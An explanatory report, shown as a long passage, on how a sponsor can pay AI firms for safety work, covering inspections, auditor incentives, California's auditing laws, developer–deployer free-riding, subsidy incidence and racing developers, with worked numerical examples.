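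The sponsor could also reinspect every firm that fails the first inspection. If the false alarm rate is 40% and the two inspections make independent mistakes, 16% of honest firms would fail both. With the $400,000 penalty, a second inspection lowers an honest firm's chance of ruin from one in six to one in 16 and raises the sponsor's total cost by only $2,600, which seems well worth the money. Without a penalty, it raises the total cost from $170,000 to $203,000, because more cheating firms would also pass.

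### Paying for the work that shows

Firms usually do several kinds of safety work, and a sponsor may be able to see only some of them. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying for a task that can be measured may draw effort away from one that can't. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores may get less teaching of what the tests don't cover.

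Suppose the medical software firm's clinicians do two things. They run scripted tests, x, which leave logs. They also read unusual transcripts closely, y, looking for errors that nobody thought to test for, and this leaves almost no trace. Each unit of either practice is worth 1 to the firm because it pleases customers. The total cost is:

½(x² + y²) + ½xy

The first part means that each practice becomes more expensive the more the firm does of it. The second part means that doing more of one also makes the other more expensive, because the same clinicians do both. The firm keeps adding work until the next unit costs as much as it is worth:

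x + ½y = 1

y + ½x = 1

The solution is 0.67 units each of x and y. If the sponsor pays 0.5 for each unit of x, the right side of the first equation rises to 1.5, and the firm raises x to 1.33 and cuts y to 0.33.

If a unit of close reading prevents three times as much harm as a unit of scripted testing, patients' total safety falls from 2.67 to 2.33. This happens even though the sponsor has paid 0.67 and its inspectors report that testing has doubled. In this example, the firm gives up one unit of close reading for every two units of testing it adds, so the payment reduces safety whenever a unit of close reading prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of testing.

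These conclusions depend on the two practices competing for the same people, as they almost certainly do at a small firm with one clinician. If clinicians instead used the test logs to choose which transcripts to read, so that the last term in the cost were −½xy, the same payment would increase both kinds of work. A sponsor should therefore find out who does the hidden work before paying for the visible work.

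### Getting the hidden work done

The table compares several ways of paying the same firm. It leaves out the cost of inspections.

| What the sponsor pays | Visible work (x) | Hidden work (y) | Safety (x + 3y) | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 per unit of x | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 per unit of each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 per unit of y | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4.33 | 0.67 |
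| 0.25 per unit of safety | 0.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 1.25 |

The sponsor's simplest option is to weaken the incentive by paying a flat sum for joining the scheme, or very little per test. This avoids the harm of drawing clinicians away from close reading, but it doesn't add any safety work. It suits firms whose customers already demand most of the work, and these firms need a subsidy least.

A sponsor can do better if it can observe the hidden work at some expense. Suppose a thorough visit, in which a clinician rereads a sample of transcripts with the firm's staff, reveals y, the amount of close reading. The sponsor makes one visit in four thorough, without saying in advance which, and pays 2 per unit of close reading it finds, so the firm expects 0.5 per unit on average. If the sponsor also pays 0.5 for scripted tests, both practices rise to 1 and safety rises to 4. If it pays nothing for the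 tests, safety rises slightly higher and the sponsor spends less. The sponsor can pay only for the work that is hardest to see because the firm already has its own reasons to run the tests.

Thorough audits are expensive, especially at small firms, and they give firms more reason to hide problems. Wang and colleagues model a firm that discovers a fault at some unpredictable time and can report it, repair it quietly, or spend money hiding it from auditors. In their model, the best policy encourages reporting by paying part of the repair bill. The clothing company Levi's also encourages disclosure, by working with suppliers that disclose a problem and dropping those that conceal one.

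Suppose repairing a fault costs the software firm $100,000 and hiding it perfectly costs $30,000. Whatever the penalty, the firm will pay at most $30,000 towards the repair, because hiding the fault is cheaper than paying more. The sponsor therefore has to pay at least $70,000. A harsher penalty would only make hiding more attractive. But the faults in Wang and colleagues' model appear by chance, so this reasoning doesn't justify sharing the cost of faults that firms caused by skipping tests.

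The best timing for audits depends partly on how well the firm can hide problems. When hiding always works, the payer does best to charge the firm a small share of the repair bill at first and raise that share over time, which rewards prompt reporting. Once the share equals the cost of hiding, the payer audits after a random delay. If the audit finds nothing, the share drops and the cycle starts again. A fixed audit schedule is best only when hiding is expensive and unreliable and the firm can't afford the repair alone. Wang and colleagues also find that as hiding becomes less effective, audits should become more frequent at first and then less frequent. Presumably this is because audits achieve little when hiding nearly always works, and few are needed when it rarely does.

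A sponsor can pay for results instead of watching the work. In the table, paying 0.25 for each unit of safety raises safety to 5 without any inspection. This works only if the sponsor can measure safety, which is extremely expensive when harms are rare. Suppose careful testing cuts the yearly chance of a serious injury from 2% to 1%. If an injury counts as a failed inspection, the detection rate is 2% and the false alarm rate is 1%. Under the earlier formula, the sponsor would pay $200,000 for $100,000 of work, and after an injury the firm would return that payment and pay another $9.8 million. If the sponsor could not impose a penalty, it would have to pay $10 million for every year without an injury.

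Paying for results can go wrong even when errors are common. If the sponsor bases payment on how many errors clinics report, the software firm gains by making errors harder to report.

A sponsor can also offer terms that only compliant firms would accept. One way is to charge an entry fee, as in the licences that Singh and colleagues study. Suppose inspections fail 80% of cheats and 10% of honest firms. The sponsor charges each firm $28,600 to enter, inspects every one, and pays $142,900 to each firm that passes. A cheat passes one time in five, so on average it only recovers its fee. An honest firm receives $128,600 on average, which covers the fee and the $100,000 test.

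This costs the sponsor $120,000 per firm, compared with $148,600 without the fee. The fee works like the deposits discussed earlier. The paper's general rule is that a non-compliant firm's chance of passing must be no higher than the fee divided by the most a firm can earn, which is 20% here.

Singh and colleagues tested their scheme on image classifiers that distinguish water birds from land birds. One classifier relied on the background, which fails when a water bird is standing on land. The entry fee was 15 and the most a licence could earn was 250. As the number of test pictures grew, the better classifier's licence reached the maximum, while the other's never earned back the fee. Nearly all of the difference came from hard pictures. A sponsor should therefore spend money on difficult recordings before paying for longer tests.

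The scheme assumes that firms know whether they comply and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. But a startup close to bankruptcy might pay the fee and hope to get lucky. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the separate minimums for each group of patients with a weighted average, so that firms can't mix failing systems into one that passes. This closes the loophole but lets a firm offset poor transcription of one accent with excellent transcription of another, which may be what the sponsor wanted to prevent.

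### When firms choose their own auditors

All of these schemes need an inspector who reports honestly. Outside auditors may have reasons not to, particularly if the audited firm chooses and pays them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently did not take the measurements at all.

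In the experiment, researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of similar size and left one under the old system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

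Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit. Auditors reported airborne particle levels just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, at 73% of factories, but repeat measurements found levels in that range at only 19%. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

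Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings are real. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so the others had less to fear from an honest audit.

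The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced all its parts together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay mattered. Higher fees alone seem an unlikely explanation, because taking real measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee added only about 21,000 to its income. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat measurements would do little good, for example, if factories could still choose lenient auditors.

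An AI sponsor could copy most of this by choosing auditors at random, paying them itself and repeating some of their work. The repeats would be harder to interpret than repeat samples from a chimney, which should give similar results when two chemists take them ten days apart. Two teams that search a model for dangerous behaviour may find different faults even if both are honest and competent, and the developer may have updated the model between the two searches. If the sponsor paid auditors for agreeing with one another, they might all run the same obvious tests.

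For some practices, the sponsor could plant errors instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the payer secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. A sponsor could put a wrong dose into an invented patient's notes and see whether the clinic's reviewer notices. This would make human review, which otherwise leaves little evidence, almost as easy to check as a login screen.

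### How to reward private inspectors

The Gujarat reform paid auditors the same amount whatever they found. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains why paying them for each violation they uncover can fail. In its model, AI companies must hire a private regulator licensed by the government. A good regulator invests in staff and tools and, in the main example, detects unsafe work 60% of the time. A regulator that doesn't make this investment detects nothing. Companies see which kind they have before they decide how careful to be.

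If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches, companies work safely whenever they face a good regulator. The regulator then catches nobody and earns nothing, so it stops investing, and the companies go back to unsafe work. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back from any that misses unsafe work, so that a good regulator earns the most when companies are safe.

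To deter cheap regulation, the payment has to exceed:

extra cost of good regulation / (1 − q²)

Here q is the chance that a cheap regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because each regulator oversees two competing companies and keeps its payment only if it catches both. Suppose good regulation costs an extra $100,000. If a cheap regulator never catches anyone, any payment above $100,000 is enough. If it catches unsafe companies half the time, the payment must exceed about $133,000.

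The formula's weak point is its assumption that the government always discovers what the regulator missed. If the government found out only one time in five, the payment would have to rise from $100,000 to $500,000. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme requires the government to monitor AI companies itself, which removes part of the reason for hiring private regulators. They also find that generous payments can lead regulators to slow down companies whose products pose little risk.

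The case against bounties depends on companies knowing how good their regulator is, as companies that choose their own auditors probably do. If companies can't tell, some will risk being caught and a good regulator will catch some of them, so bounties might work better than the model predicts.

### California's auditing laws

SB 813, one of two AI auditing laws California enacted in September 2026, requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how it will recognise expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations (GovBuddy legislation tracker, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies don't have to hire one, but those that do can choose the auditor and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

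The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not have a financial interest that would impair its independence, or seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred the auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register.

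SB 813's rules resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, where auditors also needed official approval and risked losing it. The bill bans tying an auditor's pay to its findings, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The bill also has no provision for repeating a sample of audits. Recognised auditors must report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but not on how often their findings turned out to be wrong.

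California's auditors may still do better than Gujarat's did. Under SB 813, an audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A company might therefore pay more for an auditor that a court would believe. But it would also prefer a favourable report, and it's hard to say which motive would be stronger.

MLex describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements. Compulsory audits would probably increase the demand for lenient auditors, because companies that are forced into an audit may be less interested in learning from it than volunteers are, and may only want the certificate. A sponsor can avoid much of this problem without waiting for new legislation by drawing an auditor at random from the state's register for each firm and paying the auditor directly.

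## Paying the model developer or the deployer

An honest auditor can tell the sponsor how safe a product is. But that safety depends on both the developer and the software firm, and each may do less if it expects the other to do more. A sponsor that pays one of them therefore has to predict how the other will respond. If it predicts wrongly, its payment can make the product less safe.

### How two firms share the work

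*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari) models a developer and a deployer that first agree how to split the revenue from a product. The developer then trains the AI model, and the deployer sees the result and adapts it. The developer adds an amount of safety u, and the deployer adds v. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises with u + v. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further unit costs more than the last.

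In the simplest version, revenue equals u + v, the costs are u² and v², and the firms split the revenue equally. Their profits are:

developer: ½(u + v) − u²

deployer: ½(u + v) − v²

Another unit of safety brings the developer 0.5 in revenue and costs it 2u, so the developer stops adding safety at u = 0.25. The deployer stops at v = 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

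Both firms would like more safety than this. If each added 0.5, each would earn 0.25. But each firm pays the full cost of what it adds and collects only half of the revenue, so neither has a reason to add that much on its own. The developer also can't rely on a promise from the deployer, because the deployer earns more by breaking it once the model is finished.

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product, which already has a safety of 0.5, to have a safety of at least 0.49, and holds only the deployer responsible. The developer now knows that the deployer must make up any shortfall. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the deployer has to supply the whole 0.49, which still leaves the deployer a profit of about 0.005. The developer then earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875, so it chooses to spend nothing, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

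With equal shares, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A standard of 0.6 raises safety because the deployer would lose money meeting it alone, so the developer contributes. But the developer adds only 0.05, just enough to keep the deployer in business with no profit.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that some weak standard on the deployer backfires for any revenue split that gives both firms a share. A later version of the abstract extends the warning to weak standards that fall "predominantly" on deployers. The damage is greater when the developer's share is larger.

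The fall in safety can also be quite small. In the paper's example, the firms know about the 0.49 standard when they negotiate, and they choose the revenue split that maximizes their total profit. The developer takes 88% of the revenue, each firm adds 0.245 to safety, and safety falls by just 2%. The deployer is left with no profit, so it suffers much more than the customers do.

Standards on both firms work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each firm adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, the outcome both wanted but could not arrange. Each firm can count on the other to do its part, and the two would be willing to pay for the regulation. According to the article in Fast Company Middle East, however, the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show which legal instrument a government should use.

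### How a payment can lower safety

The paper's equations can be used to work out the effects of subsidies, which the paper itself does not study. The payments below are invented, and the firms keep their equal shares.

Suppose a sponsor pays the deployer 0.05 if the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.45. The sponsor might want to bring weak products up to a minimum and not know that this one is already at 0.5. The developer responds by adding nothing. The deployer would then earn 0.0625 by adding its usual 0.25, but 0.0725 by adding 0.45 and collecting the payment, so it adds 0.45 and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

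The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.225, while the deployer's falls from 0.1875 to 0.0725, even though the sponsor paid the deployer. The deployer still takes the money because that is its best choice once the developer has finished the model. A payment of only 0.01 does the same damage to safety. The developer then adds 0.1 and the deployer adds 0.35, so safety is again 0.45.

| What the sponsor pays | Developer adds (u) | Deployer adds (v) | Safety | Amount paid |
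|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.05 to the deployer if the product reaches 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 to the deployer if the product reaches 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 to the deployer if it adds 0.45 itself | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 to the developer for each unit it adds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 to the deployer for each unit it adds | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
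| 0.1 to the deployer for each unit of the product's safety | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.055 |

A threshold payment, a fixed sum for reaching a set safety level, backfires here because the level is below what the firms already achieve and applies to the whole product. If the sponsor instead pays the deployer 0.05 for adding 0.45 to safety by itself, total safety rises to 0.70. The developer can no longer leave its share of the work to the deployer, because the deployer would not be paid for doing it.

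The sponsor could measure what the deployer adds by comparing the developer's model with the finished product on the same recordings. This seems feasible for transcription errors. It is harder if the developer updates the model every few weeks, because the baseline changes with each update.

A threshold on the whole product can also work if it is high enough. At 0.60, the deployer needs the developer's help to qualify, and the developer provides some because it shares in the extra revenue. In principle, the same 0.05 could lift safety to 1. But if the sponsor set the threshold at 1.1, the developer would consider it unreachable, and safety would stay at 0.5. A sponsor has to know both firms' costs to set the threshold this well.

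A per-unit payment has the advantage of working even if the sponsor doesn't know the starting level. If the sponsor pays the developer 0.1 for each unit of safety it adds, another unit is worth 0.6 to the developer instead of 0.5, so the developer adds 0.30. The deployer still adds 0.25, and safety rises to 0.55.

This protection is expensive because 0.025 of the 0.03 pays for work the developer was already doing. A sponsor that knew the developer's costs exactly could get the same result by offering the developer slightly more than 0.0025 for adding 0.30. The most wasteful option in the table is to pay the deployer for every unit of the product's safety, because the deployer is then also paid for what the developer did.

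### When the developer's work replaces the deployers'

Per-unit payments do not reduce the other firm's work in this example because customers value each additional unit of safety equally. In practice, fixing the tenth most common error is probably worth less to them than fixing the most common one. In that case, if the developer does more, the deployer has less reason to do anything.

Tsoy's model of one developer and several competing deployers allows for this. Safety work means collecting examples and training the model on them. The developer collects n examples. Because they are less relevant to any particular product, they are worth only n^ρ of a deployer's own examples, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each deployer then decides how many of its own examples, e, to add:

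e = max(0, T − n^ρ)

T = (β × h × A / w)^(1/(1 + β))

T is the deployer's target. It rises with h, the size of the accident costs that more examples could remove, and with A, the amount of profit a deployer loses when its costs rise. It falls with w, the price of an example. The exponent β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents. If the developer's work, which is worth n^ρ, falls short of T, each deployer collects enough examples to make up the difference; otherwise the deployers collect none. The product's total safety is therefore the larger of T and n^ρ.

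The developer's own choice depends on which of these situations it is in. Let N be the number of deployers, g the share of their gains that the developer captures through its fees, and c its cost per example. The developer collects the smaller of these two amounts (or stays at the model's starting level, if that is higher):

while deployers still collect examples: n = (g × N × ρ × w / c)^(1/(1 − ρ))

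once they have stopped: n = (g × N × ρ × β × h × A / c)^(1/(1 + ρβ))

While the deployers are still collecting examples, the developer earns money by saving them that expense, which is why w appears in the first formula. Once they stop, the developer earns money only by preventing accidents.

In a hypothetical case, ten medical software firms are the deployers, and each pays $100 per example because a clinician has to check it. The developer pays $5 per example. Its 2,500 examples are worth as much to a deployer as 50 of the deployer's own (ρ = ½), and the developer captures half of the deployers' gains. A product with a total of 100 examples loses $10,000 a year to accidents, and doubling the number of examples halves the loss (β = 1).

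| Situation | Developer's examples | Each deployer adds | Total safety | Cost to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deployers, no subsidy | 2,500 | 50 | 100 | $0 |
| Sponsor pays half the developer's costs | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | $25,000 |
| Sponsor pays half the deployers' costs | 625 | 116 | 141 | $58,000 |
| 40 deployers, no subsidy | 15,900 | 0 | 126 | $0 |
| Sponsor pays half the developer's costs | 25,200 | 0 | 159 | $63,000 |
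| Sponsor pays half the deployers' costs | 10,000 | 41 | 141 | $83,000 |

With ten deployers, paying half the developer's costs leads the developer to collect four times as many examples, but the deployers stop collecting any and the products are no safer. The sponsor spends $25,000 without preventing any accidents. The industry does reach the same level of safety for $12,500 less, because the deployers save $50,000 between them while the developer's work costs an extra $37,500.

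A large enough subsidy to the developer does help. If the sponsor pays three-quarters of the developer's costs, total safety reaches 126, at a cost of about $60,000. Paying half the deployers' costs raises total safety to 141 for roughly the same money. This subsidy also displaces some work, since the developer cuts its examples from 2,500 to 625, but the deployers more than make up for the cut because their target has risen.

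With 40 deployers, the developer earns fees from so many customers that it does all the safety work itself. Paying half its costs raises safety from 126 to 159, while paying half the deployers' costs achieves less for more money. Paying a quarter of the deployers' costs would achieve nothing, because at $75 per example their target would be 115, which the developer already exceeds.

Before a sponsor pays the developer to fix a fault, it should find out whether deployers are already working on it. The answer can differ between faults. Tsoy extends the model to several kinds of safety problem and finds that firms choose their investment in each one separately. If a sponsor pays a developer to reduce misheard drug names, software firms may stop correcting drug names, but the payment gives them no reason to stop testing microphones.

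The formulas above assume that all deployers are identical. In an appendix, Tsoy allows each deployer to have its own target and finds that the developer behaves in much the same way. Suppose a travel chatbot has a target of 60 and a medical product a target of 140, and a subsidy raises the value of the developer's work from 50 to 100. The travel chatbot's safety rises from 60 to 100, while the medical product's stays at 140. Paying the developer therefore improves the least safe products but not the safest ones. If most of the preventable harm comes from medical products whose targets already exceed the value of the developer's work, the sponsor should pay their makers instead.

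Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, so a subsidised firm in the model never takes the money and skips the work. If deployers are much harder to inspect than the developer, as small firms usually are, the case for paying them is weaker than it looks in the table. The model leaves out catastrophes, so its formulas can't be used to calculate how much a payment to prevent them would improve safety.

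### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the finished product never backfires by leading the developer to invest less. Tsoy says this result differs from that of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* because that paper uses simple quadratic costs and does not treat competition and bargaining directly.

When the firms negotiate also seems to matter. In the backfiring model, they agree on their shares before either does any safety work, so the developer can leave the work to the deployer without losing its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate fees after the developer has trained the AI model. A deployer that faces a large safety bill will pay less for the AI model, so the developer loses money by neglecting safety.

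The better description probably depends on the deployer. A large hospital supplier may renegotiate its contract every year and can ask for a discount if the model needs a lot of correction. A five-person software firm pays the published price however much correction the model needs. A sponsor should worry more about its payment backfiring when it pays firms like the software firm, or when the developer and deployer have a long contract with fixed terms.

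### Who keeps the subsidy

When a sponsor pays one firm, another may take much of the benefit by changing its prices. Chinese cities already subsidize computing power. Beijing offers 100 million yuan a year to firms that provide services based on large models, covering up to 30% of their computing expenses. Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan and covers up to 50%.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, work out who gains from such a subsidy. In their model, one developer serves two competing deployers, much as OpenAI has supplied two rival makers of legal assistants, Harvey and Thomson Reuters. Each deployer prepares its own data and pays the developer one price to train the AI model further on that data, using the developer's computers, and a second price each time a customer uses the product. More training data makes the product better, and customers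 respond to both quality and price.

When the government covers part of the developer's computing costs, the developer charges less for training. Deployers buy more training, their products improve, and customers use them more. The developer then raises the price it charges deployers for each use. The developer and consumers always gain from the subsidy, though consumers often gain less than it costs. Deployers can lose, because the extra they spend on preparing data and on each use can exceed what they save on training.

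Whether deployers lose depends on the cost of computing. If computing is expensive, they buy little training, so a lower price saves them little. The invented example below uses the model's formulas to calculate how much each group gains for every $100 the government spends on a 30% subsidy, when competition on price and quality is equally strong.

| | Cheap computing | Expensive computing |
|---|---|---|
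| Consumers | +$105 | +$65 |
| Developer | +$90 | +$77 |
| Both deployers together | +$18 | −$9 |

The gains add up to more than $100 because better products create additional value. Consumers gain slightly more than the government spends when computing is cheap. They gain much less when it is expensive, and the developer then gains more than they do. Qian and colleagues also find that even when computing is cheap, a subsidy stops being worthwhile for consumers once it covers too large a share of the cost, because the government then pays for a lot of extra training that improves products only a little.

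The government could give the money to the deployers as vouchers for training, but that alone probably wouldn't help them, because a developer with no close rival could raise the price of training by the value of the voucher. Similarly, Tsoy reports that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability for accidents from the deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and nobody's profits or safety work change.

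A sponsor has more control if it pays for work that deployers do with their own staff, such as clinician review of transcripts, because the developer doesn't sell that work. It could also require a subsidised developer to freeze its prices for the length of the scheme. The freeze would have to cover both training and use, or the developer could make up for the frozen price by raising the other one.

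The model is about quality that customers can see and will pay for. If customers can't tell whether a product has become safer, deployers have little reason to buy more safety training just because it is cheaper, and more of the subsidy may fund work the developer would have done anyway. A general subsidy for computing power therefore seems a poor way to buy safety. The sponsor would do better to pay for a specific practice and check that the firm carried it out.

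### When neither firm can see the other's work

The developer and the deployer often know little more about each other's safety practices than the sponsor does. For example, a clinic can't see how carefully the developer trained the model, and the developer can't see whether the clinic's doctors read the notes. Economists call this two-sided moral hazard.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies a professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, who uses an AI system to make a decision that could harm someone else. The system is either reliable or "hallucinating", in which case its advice is no better than a coin toss. The developer can spend money, unobserved by others, to make the system reliable more often. The professional can pay to check the advice, which catches some of the hallucinations.

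If the law makes the user pay for any harm, the user checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because users can't see how reliable the system is and so won't pay extra for reliability. If the law makes the developer pay instead, the developer invests, but a user with little reputation to lose stops checking.

Whether it is better to make the user or the developer liable depends on how reliable the system already is. In one of the paper's illustrations, a bad decision does other people harm worth five times what a good one is worth to the user, and a check costs 5% of that value and catches 80% of hallucinations. The paper's formulas then imply that a liable user will ignore the system if it is reliable less than 14% of the time, check its output between 14% and 89%, and trust it without checking above 89%. On the same figures, making the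 user liable is better for society if the system is reliable less than about 65% of the time without further investment. Above that, making the developer liable is better, because improving the model is more valuable than checking its output.

The paper is about liability, but a sponsor faces a similar choice. As long as a model makes many errors that a person can catch, paying deployers for human review seems better. As the model improves, the sponsor should consider moving the money to the developer. A scheme that kept paying clinics for the same review could end up buying checks that rarely find anything.

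Helping deployers check better can also make the developer less careful. De Chiara and colleagues find that a liable developer may invest too little in accuracy when users check better, because users will catch more of its mistakes before they cause harm. And if the law excuses users who can show that they checked, they check too often. Sometimes they go ahead even after a check finds a problem, because they checked only for the legal protection. If a sponsor pays a clinic for each check, the clinic could behave the same way.

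Much of this problem disappears if everyone can see how reliable the model is. Deployers will then pay more for a better model, so the developer has a reason to improve it even though the deployer bears the liability. In the paper, both firms then do the right amount of safety work. This is a good argument for paying an independent body to test models and publish the results, which would give both firms more reason to do safety work without the sponsor paying them for it. The approach depends on deployers being able to switch models or bargain over price, and on the tests measuring errors that matter in the deployers' own products.

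### Paying both firms for the result

Sometimes a sponsor can measure only the two firms' combined results. It may know how often wrong drugs appear in finished notes, but not whether the model transcribed them wrongly or the software firm's changes introduced them. It could pay both firms for reducing these errors. If they split one payment, each will put in less effort, as in a group of small firms.

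Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argues that an outside principal can solve this problem because it does not have to pay out exactly what the team earns. If the sponsor in the example with u and v pays each firm 0.5 per unit of the product's safety, on top of the firm's half of the revenue, each firm gains the full value of what it adds. Each firm then adds 0.5, and safety doubles to 1. The sponsor pays out 1 in total.

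It can recover all of this by charging each firm 0.5 to join. After the fee, each firm earns 0.25, compared with 0.1875 without the scheme. The two firms could not run such a scheme themselves, because they would have to pay out 2 for every unit of safety that earns them 1. Tsoy similarly suggests that in markets with many deployers, a regulator could tax the firms to finance part of a subsidy to the developer.

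If the deployer is too small to pay the fee, the sponsor could waive it and accept a net cost of 0.5. The sponsor could also charge the developer slightly more than 0.5, since the developer would otherwise have a net gain of 0.0625.

Joint payments are less attractive when results depend heavily on luck. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that Holmstrom's solution does not generally produce the best level of effort if the team's members dislike risk. Joint payments also suit small teams better. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the payer sees only their joint output. One developer and one software firm might be a suitable team, but a developer and a thousand software firms would not be, because no single software firm could noticeably change the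 joint output.

The firms might also make a private deal at the sponsor's expense. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study agents who work one after the other on a project, know things the payer doesn't, and can collude. This describes a developer and a deployer rather well, since they already have a contract with each other. If the two firms in the example acted as one, they would earn 2 for each unit of safety, 1 from customers and 1 from the sponsor. They would raise safety to 2, and the sponsor would pay 2 and recover only 1 in fees.

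However, firms that could make and enforce such a deal would not have needed the sponsor, because they would already have agreed to add 0.5 each to maximise their joint profit. A sponsor should therefore read the contract between the two firms before offering them a joint payment. If the contract already makes the developer share the cost of fixing errors in the deployer's product, it may have removed much of the free-riding.

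### Choosing whom to pay for medical notes

For the medical notes, whom the sponsor should pay depends on the fault. If the model mistranscribes a common drug name and none of the software firms is correcting it, the sponsor should pay the developer, because the repair will improve every product built on the model. If the software firms are already correcting the error, paying the developer will mostly save those firms money.

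The software firm, however, has the recordings it needs to find errors with local accents, so the sponsor should pay that firm for the improvement it makes to the developer's model. A fixed sum for reaching a minimum accuracy would be risky, since the developer might respond by doing less. Only the clinic can make sure doctors read the notes, so it should get any payment for human review, at least while the software makes enough mistakes for the review to be useful.

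If a product has one developer and one deployer, and the sponsor can't tell which of them caused an error, a joint payment is reasonable for common mistakes. For rare disasters, where results are weak evidence of how careful the firms were, the sponsor has to pay for specified work and inspect it.

The sponsor should measure what both firms do, whichever one it pays. In the example where a payment lowered safety, the deployer's own contribution rose from 0.25 to 0.45, so a sponsor that looked only at the deployer would have reported a success. To notice that the developer had stopped contributing, it would have had to test the developer's model before the scheme began and again afterwards.

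## Subsidies among competing developers

Several companies are racing to build the most capable AI model, so paying one developer also changes what its rivals do. In Tsoy's model, competition among deployers encourages safety because safer software lowers their costs. But when developers compete for a single large prize, the computing power and time one spends on safety can let a rival get ahead. If a sponsor makes one developer stronger, the others may cut their safety work to keep up, and an accident at any of them could hurt everyone.

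### Cheaper computing in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each firm buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a firm's chance of winning. A disaster at any firm destroys the prize and harms them all. A firm's expected payoff is:

S × q − (1 − S) × L − r × (x + y)

S is the chance that no firm causes a disaster, and q is the firm's chance of winning a prize worth 1. L is what a disaster would cost the firm. The firm pays a price r for each unit of computing, and uses x units for safety and y for performance. These determine its performance, P, and its odds of avoiding a disaster:

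P = B × y^β

odds = A × x^α / P^θ

A and B measure how productive the firm's safety and performance work is, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing improves each. The exponent θ represents the "safety tax", the extra work needed to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 2, doubling performance cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster to a quarter of what they were.

If a firm doubles both kinds of computing, its odds of a safe outcome change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both ½, the odds rise by 19% if θ is ½ and fall by 29% if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that making computing cheaper for identical firms raises safety only if θ is less than α/β. They checked this and their other claims by solving many numerical cases, but did not prove them.

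Nobody seems to know what θ is for frontier AI. Safety benchmark scores tend to rise with general ability, as Arbel noted, which suggests that θ is low for everyday errors. θ may well be higher for disasters that only a very capable system could cause. If so, a general computing subsidy would reduce the errors that customers already complain about but increase the risks for which a sponsor's money is most needed.

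The table uses invented figures to apply the model to two identical firms. The prize is $1 billion, and a disaster would cost each firm $1 billion. The other inputs are α = β = ½, θ = 2, A = 5, B = 1 and r = 1.

| What the sponsor pays for | Chance of a disaster | Cost to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | $0 |
| Half of both firms' computing | 10.6% | $150 million |
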